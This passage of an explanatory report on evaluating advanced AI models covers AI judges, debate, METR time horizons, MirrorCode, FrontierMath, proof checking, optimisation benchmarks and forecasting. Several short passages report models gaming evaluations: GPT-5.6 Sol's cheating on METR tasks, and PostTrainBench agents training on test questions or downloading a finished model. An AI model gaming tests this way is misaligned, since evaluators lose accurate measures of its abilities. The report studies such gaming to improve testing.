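| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The AI judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. The experts found that Fable 5 met 3.5 percentage points more of the checklist than GPT-5.5, while the AI judge put the lead at 9.9 points. The AI judge's ranking is enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model is better, but its scores could badly mislead someone deciding whether Fable 5 is worth a higher price.

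The AI judge's rankings also agreed with individual experts' rankings more than the experts' rankings agreed with one another. The rank correlation was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an expert, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. This is probably because the judge was more consistent than a single expert. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the result as an artefact of the judge's exaggerated scores, but simply stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't raise a rank correlation.

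An AI judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other just by being more consistent, without having better insight. Two experts' scores for the same answer had a correlation of 0.29. If the rest of the variation in their scores was independent noise, a judge that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.54 (the square root of 0.29) with a single expert. A much worse judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, would reach 0.32, which is still higher than the 0.29 between experts.

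He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, describe two other ways an AI judge can appear superhuman. They reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, messages explaining code changes, and the readability of code.

The first problem is that researchers often compare the AI judge with the median of several people's ratings, but compare people only with one another. This favors the AI because the median is less noisy than any one rating. In ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 on the messages that people disagreed about most, while the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the others, agreement was 0.57, and the remaining gap could easily be chance.

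The second problem is that choosing disputed items skews the comparison. If researchers pick the summaries on which the raters disagreed, those raters will have low agreement, and anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection will look better. When one research team put a human rater in the AI judge's place, that person had an equally large lead.

Over all the items, the best judge from each original study did worse than the human baseline on every quality rated, although the gap on readability could have been due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges. For judging explanations, the human baseline was 0.78 and GPT-4 scored 0.75, but the newer models scored only 0.60 to 0.64. These lower scores don't prove that the newer models are worse judges, because He and colleagues reused prompts designed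 for the older models, and the human raters included volunteers and students, with whom a better judge might rightly disagree.

EuroExec avoids both problems because it compared the AI judge with individual experts on the same questions. Its AI judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than a panel.

An AI judge may do better if experts tell it what to look for. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists about how they assess AI answers on the news. They turned the interviews into written standards and refined an AI judge until it reproduced experts' labels. They then compared it with a judge whose rubric was written by the AI agent Claude Code without the experts' standards or labels.

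| Agreement with experts | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources are bad | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Ranking of sources | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Ranking of whole answers by their sourcing | 0.14 | 0.37 |

On all three measures, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The improvement on bad sources is very large, but part of it arose because only one of the judges had received the experts' list of categories that count as bad, such as commercial content. Most of the authors also work for Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind. Still, the result is consistent with DEER, in which specialists' guidance also brought AI judges closer to human scores.

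Even with guidance, the judge's ranking of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts'. This is the smallest of the figures and the most relevant to long reports, and it covers only sourcing, which is much easier to define than insight. Guidance also contains only what the experts thought of in advance, so, like a rubric, it can miss what makes an answer good when the reason is unexpected.

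### The dispute over GDPval-AA

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, the AI-judged version of GDPval whose ratings OpenAI cited for GPT-5.6. It uses GDPval's public tasks.

In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI at work, urged people to stop reporting the GDPval-AA benchmark. An AI-written news item, gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), quotes him as saying that using Gemini 3.1 to judge other models' answers to public questions "tells us nothing".

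A single judge's preferences affect every rating, so if Gemini 3.1 Pro favours answers like its own, Google's models gain an unfair advantage. Developers can also train on public tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also much weaker at this work than many of the models it judges, according to OpenAI's GDPval scores from the same month.

An AI judge doesn't have to be as good as the models it rates, as the chess program Crafty showed. Without one, professionals would need thousands of hours to detect a 20-point lead. An AI judge can rate every new model within days of its release, and it applies the same standard to all of them.

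An AI judge's scores therefore do tell us something. EuroExec's AI judge ranked six models in the right order on similar work, and a lead as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's 254 points over GPT-5.5 probably reflects a real difference. A lead of 20 points may reflect only the judge's preferences, however many comparisons it makes. EuroExec also suggests that AI judges may exaggerate the gaps between models.

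Artificial Analysis could settle much of the dispute by having professionals judge a few hundred of the pairs its AI judge has already compared, and publishing how often the two agree for each pairing of models. Repeating the ratings with AI judges from other companies would show whether Gemini rates related models too highly, though it wouldn't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

### Critics and debaters

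AI models can help human judges instead of replacing them. A reader may need a day to find the one bad choice of data in a forty-page report. If an AI critic points out that the staff survey on page 12 missed everyone who had already resigned, the reader can confirm it in a minute.

Critiques could let a judge compare models using far fewer reports. In the earlier example of two models with different shares of flawed reports, a judge who catches 60% of the flaws instead of 30% needs 238 reports from each model instead of 830. But critics also raise bad objections. If these persuade the judge to flag 15% of the sound reports instead of 5%, the number rises to about 560.

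Critiques can help AI judges too. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judges criticised their own first verdicts for a particular bias and then judged again. On a test of bias towards long answers, this raised the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma 4 from 76.4% to 91.6%. Stronger judges had less to gain. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was already above 95% on three of the seven biases tested. However, the judges were told which bias to look for, and a judge of real reports isn't told what kind of mistake it has made.

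A critic can be wrong or misleading, and a person who couldn't find a flaw may also be unable to tell when a reported flaw isn't real. Debate is meant to address this by having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so that each can expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

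The pixel experiment that twelve models tried to reproduce was an early demonstration, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two opposing players chose the pixels.

In the best-known study with people, from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. They answered 60% correctly on their own and 88% after reading a debate between two AI models that had read the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and software showed the people which quotations were genuine.

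In Jones and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people who never learned the correct answers followed a consistently wrong AI adviser at least as often as a consistently right one. Nobody challenged the wrong adviser, so this is consistent with the debate result. But it suggests that people were poor at telling good arguments from bad ones on their own, so a debate would have to give them something they could check.

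In Khan's debates, the verified quotations did this. A five-year plan has no equivalent, because the evidence that would settle the argument doesn't exist yet. Debate might still help with brilliant ideas whose merits people can check once someone points them out. A critic that only looks for faults would probably object that the second warehouse report spends too long on bus timetables. An opponent defending the report could point to the date when resignations jumped, which the company could check against its own records.

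## Tests built from long tasks

Testers can make small differences between models easier to detect by setting longer jobs. Suppose one model gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 99.9%. Testers would have to check more than 1,000 steps from each model to detect the difference reliably. But if a job takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it, the first model finishes 37% of its jobs and the second finishes 90%. About a dozen jobs from each model are then enough to tell them apart. If a program can check whether a job succeeded, nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

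METR built the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take two hours and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task. If METR has no usable time for a task, it relies on an estimate.
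2. The model attempts each task about six to eight times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that the model got by cheating.
3. A computer fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task.
4. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

With *t* for the length of the task, the curve is

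*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

If you plot *p* against the logarithm of *t*, this gives an S-shaped logistic curve. The computer chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is

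*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Here are invented success rates for two models. *β* is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

| Task length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

Both models have a 50% horizon of four hours, but A's 80% horizon is one hour and B's is 15 minutes. A buyer who needs dependable work on short tasks should choose A. Someone with a 16-hour problem might do better with B, if they can let the model try several times and can recognise a success. Real models also have a large gap between the two horizons. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

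### What the number means

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. METR wants tasks that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

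A 50% success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who already knows the code may need far less time.

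The measure is appealing mainly because it puts very different models on one scale. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. From 2023 onwards, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 131 days. However, the doublings may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

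### Running out of tasks that models fail

A time horizon has no maximum, but testers can't measure it without tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and a model passes 80% of them. Its 50% horizon is 64 hours if *β* is 1 and 256 hours if *β* is 0.5, and the test has no tasks long enough to show which is right.

METR tried to prevent this problem in January 2026 by expanding its test from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from about three to 12 hours.

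Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that it solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

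In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR put a notice on its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Metavert also reports that in June, METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and links this to the model's cheating. When a model cheats, its horizon can depend on whether testers count those attempts as passes, count them as failures or leave them out.

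On 20 November, METR released a new version of the test with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the best models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours.

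### Why longer tests are hard to build

Timing people becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. Getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of work, which costs $160,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Specialists may charge several times as much, and testers also have to pay for failed attempts. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to do it, since many would have to leave their jobs.

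Even 50 tasks would not be enough for fine comparisons. Suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, and their success rates fall with task length about as gradually as Opus 4.6's. They would succeed on about 45% and 55% of 23-hour tasks. If each model attempts each task once, testers need about 360 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one human attempt at each task would take more than 8,000 hours in total. Testers could use fewer tasks if they ran each model repeatedly and gave both models the same tasks. But a twofold difference in horizon is large, and two leading models may be much closer.

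To save money, METR often estimates how long a task would take a person instead of timing people on it. In the January set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March 2026, METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the task's true length, and that 80% of times from a single human attempt are within a factor of three. The longest estimates are therefore likely to be too high, as are the highest marks from a noisy judge.

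METR tried to estimate how much this matters by adding more random error to the task lengths. The horizons of the strongest models tended to rise. Extrapolating back to perfectly accurate lengths suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon would be 25% to 40% shorter. This estimate is rough, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

The result also depends on the curve fitted to the data. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were better. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve less steep, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

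A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve can. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is just good at tasks of that kind.

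These problems matter more for measuring an exact horizon than for following progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because this kind of error shifts the horizons of old and new models together. It would also leave the models' order unchanged. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

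### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to get very long tasks that software can still check. The model has to rebuild an existing command-line program, which people control by typing text. It gets the program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code. It can run the copy on any input, as many times as needed, and see the output. The rebuilt program should behave exactly like the original, so testers can check it by running both on the same inputs.

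This design makes it easy to raise the difficulty. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, who led the work, says the target programs could range from ten-line utilities to projects with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel. At the time, the largest programs in the benchmark had about 100,000 lines. One was Pkl, a programming language Apple released in 2024.

Models did better than Adamczewski had expected, saturating many of the early tasks while he was still developing the benchmark. The hardest task they had definitely finished was rebuilding a converter for Markdown, a simple system for formatting text. The original converter has about 16,000 lines of code. In April 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had also rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of the same size, a task Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. The best models had not finished the largest programs, even after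 processing up to about a billion tokens, but they fairly reliably completed everything easier. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would finish the largest ones too with more tokens. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, June 2026) concludes that AI can rebuild entire programs without the original code.

MirrorCode avoids the cost of timing people, so it has no measured human times. Adamczewski estimates that the Markdown converter would take a person several weeks, but he calls this "extremely speculative". The size of the original program gives a rough ranking of the tasks by difficulty, but nobody can reliably convert it into hours. Many suitable programs are also open source, so their code may have been in a model's training data.

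He thinks that three engineers instead of mainly one would have sped up the project a lot, and that AI tools made him roughly twice as fast. His colleague Greg Burnham suggests releasing a small trial version of a benchmark first. If models pass it right away, the developers can move on to something harder before spending six months on the full version.

### Whether long tasks test judgement

Lee's main objection is that these tests use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify. In most workplaces, a job depends on other people's work, its goals may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

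The objection is especially strong when the aim is to detect brilliance. In MirrorCode, a perfect program behaves exactly like the original, so any improvement the model makes to that behavior counts as an error. METR's pass-or-fail scoring doesn't separate an outstanding result from one that just passes. Time is also a poor measure of how good an idea is. Once someone has noticed that the warehouse's evening shift ends just after the last bus, the report takes no longer to write than one recommending higher pay.

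The best reply is that finishing a long job takes some judgement. A model has to plan the work, decide when to give up on an approach and notice its own mistakes. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, finishes 90% of the 100-step jobs. Without the repairs it would finish 37%. This ability hardly shows in a short answer. Kirgis and colleagues' research agent lacked it, never returning to the ideas it had dropped.

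But a model can only recover from a mistake if it knows it has made one. In MirrorCode it can check at any time by comparing its program with the original, whereas a model writing a five-year plan has nothing to compare the plan with. The precision of the instructions may matter too. When Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, Cotra thought AI agents could already do more than a hundred hours of work on software tasks with extremely precise instructions. If more precise instructions make the horizon that much longer, we should expect vaguer ones to make it much shorter.

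Evidence from less tidy work supports the same conclusion. METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that maintainers reject much of the code that passes automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many tests by outside human researchers the same staff would find useful. Even so, models of the same generation can finish a week's worth of programming.

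In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam's comparison uses extrapolated horizons, not ones that METR measured for those models, and the human times may come from people with different experience. If a newcomer needs ten hours for a job that an experienced employee does in two, METR would call it a ten-hour task, while a company that timed its own staff would call it a two-hour one. That would account for a factor of five, but the difference between newcomers and employees would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

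Very long tasks may also stop measuring anything new. Cotra points out that month-long software projects can usually be split among several people, and year-long ones nearly always can. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly could take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. On that scale, a hard problem that takes one mathematician a year might still count as a year, but a year of routine programming would count as much less.

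A model that fails at long tasks is unlikely to produce a brilliant research report that takes weeks of work. Success at long tasks is much weaker evidence that a model will produce one, because it may be persistent enough but have no original ideas.

### Losing the upper bound

Developers use tests partly to argue that a model is safe to release. If a model repeatedly fails a task that is easier than some dangerous activity, it probably can't do that activity either. If it passes every task, testers know it can do those tasks but can't tell how much more it can do.

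Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ended at about 12 hours, so the company could release it without them. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 was only 12 hours, but its interval ended at 66 hours, so the test could not rule out that the model was over the limit. The company would have to add the safeguards, find other evidence or accept the risk.

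Even a clear failure is reliable evidence of a model's limits only if the testers gave the model a fair chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and Adamczewski expected models to finish larger programs if they could use more tokens. A company that spends little on testing could conclude that a model lacks an ability that a determined user would find.

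Burnham thinks people are too gloomy about saturation. He argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result. He also argues that a practical task that a model still fails after someone has spent half a day trying to get it to work is the start of a new benchmark. This is a good argument for continuing to build tests, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide about a release this month. The tasks that models still fail may also be the ones that need human graders, such as designing a useful test of AI. Failures on those tasks are weak evidence about whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack, where the attacker can see whether each stage has worked.

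Without an upper bound from tests, developers have to rely more on staff surveys and outside assessments, which involve more interpretation. When METR studied Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain how to combine it.

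## Measures that do not depend on a judge's opinion

Staff surveys and outside assessments are hard to interpret because they consist largely of opinions. Testers can measure some work without asking for anyone's opinion of its quality. They can check a proof with a program, time how long a piece of software takes to run, or compare an election forecast with the result. This is useful when a model may be better than every available judge. But each of these measures covers only a small part of what a reader wants from a forty-page report, and people still have to decide what to measure.

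### Unsolved problems with a checking program

MirrorCode checks a model's work against an existing program, but solutions to some problems can be checked without a known answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in early 2026. Professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve each problem, but each comes with a program, called a verifier, that can check whether a solution is correct.

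One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Nobody had found one of that size, and trying grids at random would be hopeless. But a computer can check a proposed grid within seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a model attempts each problem in the test four times, can write up to a million tokens per attempt, and can search the web and run code. If the verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician confirms it before Epoch adds it to the headline count.

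Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems in July 2026. The verifier can confirm that a solution is correct, but people must still judge how much of it came from the model. On 12 August, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. The day before, it had credited humans with solving another problem, because the solvers said they could not draw a sharp line between their own reasoning and the AI's. In September it added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

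The importance of a problem is also a matter of opinion. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, according to Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath*. Brian had rated it "moderately interesting". Epoch removed it in July because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That may be right, but problems also tend to look less impressive once somebody has solved them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the editorial board, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that tastes differ widely, even within the board.

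Suitable problems are scarce. Greg Burnham told Epoch AI's podcast that the bottleneck is coming up with problems, since each must be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. Even then, the check may not work. Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough, and a third because the smallest solution might be too large to check.

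The benchmark has two further weaknesses as a way to compare models. If one model solves four problems out of 50 and another solves one, the difference could easily be luck. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so the problem no longer tests them.

Whether a model solves a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 4% chance in four attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, and OpenAI has, so it could make many more attempts than Epoch does. A success after 500 attempts is still a solution, but it doesn't show that the model is better than one that failed four times.

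### Checked proofs and the Navier–Stokes problem

Most mathematics consists of proofs, which a computer can check if somebody writes them in a formal language. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether the idea behind it is dull or astonishing.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution on 8 September, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The agents proved that a flow can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force.

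A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to trust the agents or follow every step to know that it was correct. People still had to read the definitions, because if the definition of "smooth" had accidentally allowed a force with a sudden jump, the computer would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. Reading the definitions is much quicker than checking the proof by hand, and it doesn't require an opinion about how good the proof is.

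On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). A force of zero counts as smooth, so this proof also settles the version of the question that allows a smooth force. The second result can therefore be ranked above the first by logic alone. In most pairs of theorems, neither implies the other, so mathematicians have to judge which matters more.

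Checking a proof also doesn't establish who had the idea behind it. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Who had the idea matters when using the proof to judge OpenAI's model, because developing a known idea takes less originality than coming up with it.

The scale of the effort makes the comparison even harder. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. We can't conclude that OpenAI's model is better at mathematics without knowing how a rival would perform with the same resources.

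Other proofs from the same months were computer-checked versions of existing ones. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents finished it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. Both projects show that models can do long, exact work and catch mistakes that human readers missed. They are weaker evidence of originality, since people had already found the main ideas.

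Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies are harming mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. Solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. A proof can pass the same check whether it introduces a method other people can use or teaches nobody anything.

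Famous problems are still useful for measuring models despite that objection. If many excellent mathematicians have tried and failed to solve a problem over decades, that is good evidence that few professionals would have had the necessary idea, and it doesn't require a judge to find the proof brilliant. The evidence is much weaker for obscure problems. When AI systems began solving problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI asked how hard people had previously tried to solve them.

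The medallists' argument is stronger as a warning about the future. If companies train models mainly to get proofs accepted, models may become better at proving theorems without becoming better at explaining them. The two abilities would then be less correlated in models than they are in people.

### Optimisation without a top score

A proof is either correct or not, so checking it doesn't measure how much better one success is than another. Epoch AI recommends optimisation tasks, in which the model tries to make a number as large or small as possible, because a model that passes the human record can keep improving.

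PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours on a single graphics processor to turn a small, partly trained language model into a useful one. The score is how well the resulting model does on tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming. ALE-Bench uses problems, such as planning delivery routes, from programming contests in which nobody expects a perfect answer. In AlgoTune, models must make numerical programs run faster while still giving correct results.

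| Benchmark | Score | An early result |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Average test score of the trained model | 23.2% for the best agent, 51.1% for the developers' own versions |
| ALE-Bench | Quality of the solution, by the contest's formula | Sakana AI's agent won a similar contest in December 2025 |
| AlgoTune | Speed relative to a standard program | About 1.7 times as fast on average |

The first and third results come from models that are now old, so they are more useful for showing how the scores work than for ranking today's models. In PostTrainBench, for example, the small models' own developers reached 51.1%, and an agent could go beyond that.

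*AlgoTune* (Press et al., 2025) found that the models it tested mostly made surface-level improvements and did not discover new algorithms. A large speed-up can therefore come from competent tuning, so somebody has to read the code to learn whether a model had an original idea.

The method of averaging also affects whether a brilliant result is visible. Suppose model A makes each of ten programs twice as fast, while model B makes one program 100 times as fast and doesn't improve the other nine.

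| Average of the speed-ups | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Geometric mean | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.0 | 1.1 |

AlgoTune scores a model by the harmonic mean of its speed-ups, which prevents one freak result from dominating the score. This suits a company that wants all its software to run a little faster, but it would rank the wrong model first for someone looking for a breakthrough. Publishing the speed-up for each program lets readers compare models for either purpose.

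Models can also raise their scores without doing the work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents trained their models on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. In AlgoTune, a program could similarly recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. Keeping the inputs secret prevents this, but testers still need to read the logs for tricks they haven't thought of.

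The risk is greater outside software, where the number being measured may be a poor goal. A warehouse could reduce resignations by timing its last shift to match the bus schedule, or by hiring only people who have no chance of finding another job. Both plans would score well on a benchmark that counted resignations.

### Forecasts scored after the event

Real-world results can settle some disputes about quality that no program can settle beforehand. The simplest case is a forecast, where a model states the probability of an event and testers compare it with what happens. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only events that are still in the future when the models answer, so the outcome cannot have been in any model's training data.

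A common score is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected score is

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misjudging *p*, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A model therefore scores best on average by giving its actual estimate of the probability. The score does not depend on whether anyone finds the model's reasoning convincing, so a forecast that experts thought absurd can still score well. Move 37 was similar in that experts doubted it at first and were later won over.

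However, luck makes small differences between models slow to detect. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, model C always forecasts 50%, and model D's forecasts are always off by ten percentage points. D's expected score is worse by only 0.01. Testers would need to give both models the same 780 or so questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if many of the questions depended on the same election or the same war.

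A few brilliant forecasts may barely change a model's average score. If a model gives a 30% chance to an event that everyone else puts at 2%, and the event happens, the model's score on that question is 0.49 instead of 0.96. Over 780 questions, this improves its average by 0.0006.

Testers can score many forecasts quickly by asking about next week, but skill at short forecasts may not carry over to a five-year plan. Forecasts also have to be about events with a clear outcome. Testers can check a forecast of whether a warehouse will have fewer than 40 resignations next year, but they can't check whether the company followed the best possible plan, because nobody will see what would have happened under the other plans.

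### Research ideas carried out and then judged

Testers can get closer to the real outcome of a research idea by having someone try it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) first compared ideas that nobody had tried yet. Experts on language technology wrote 49 ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On average, they rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84.

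Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how such ideas turn out, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and assigned each an idea at random, 24 from the AI and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Other experts reviewed the papers blind.

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures, although the final difference is uncertain with only 43 projects.

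A plausible explanation for the difference is that the AI was good at writing proposals that sounded new, and reviewers could see the practical weaknesses only after someone had run the experiments. Scores also tend to fall somewhat when testers carry out only the top-rated ideas, because the highest marks from noisy judges are usually too high. That is unlikely to explain much of the difference here, since the researchers received ideas at random.

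This is the clearest evidence that a judge's opinion of an idea can favour the wrong source. But the study still depends on judges, since experts reviewed the papers, although they had more information. It also tests ideas rather than finished work, unlike *Into the Unknown*, where the agents ran the experiments themselves. The AI model is from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current models' ideas compare with people's.

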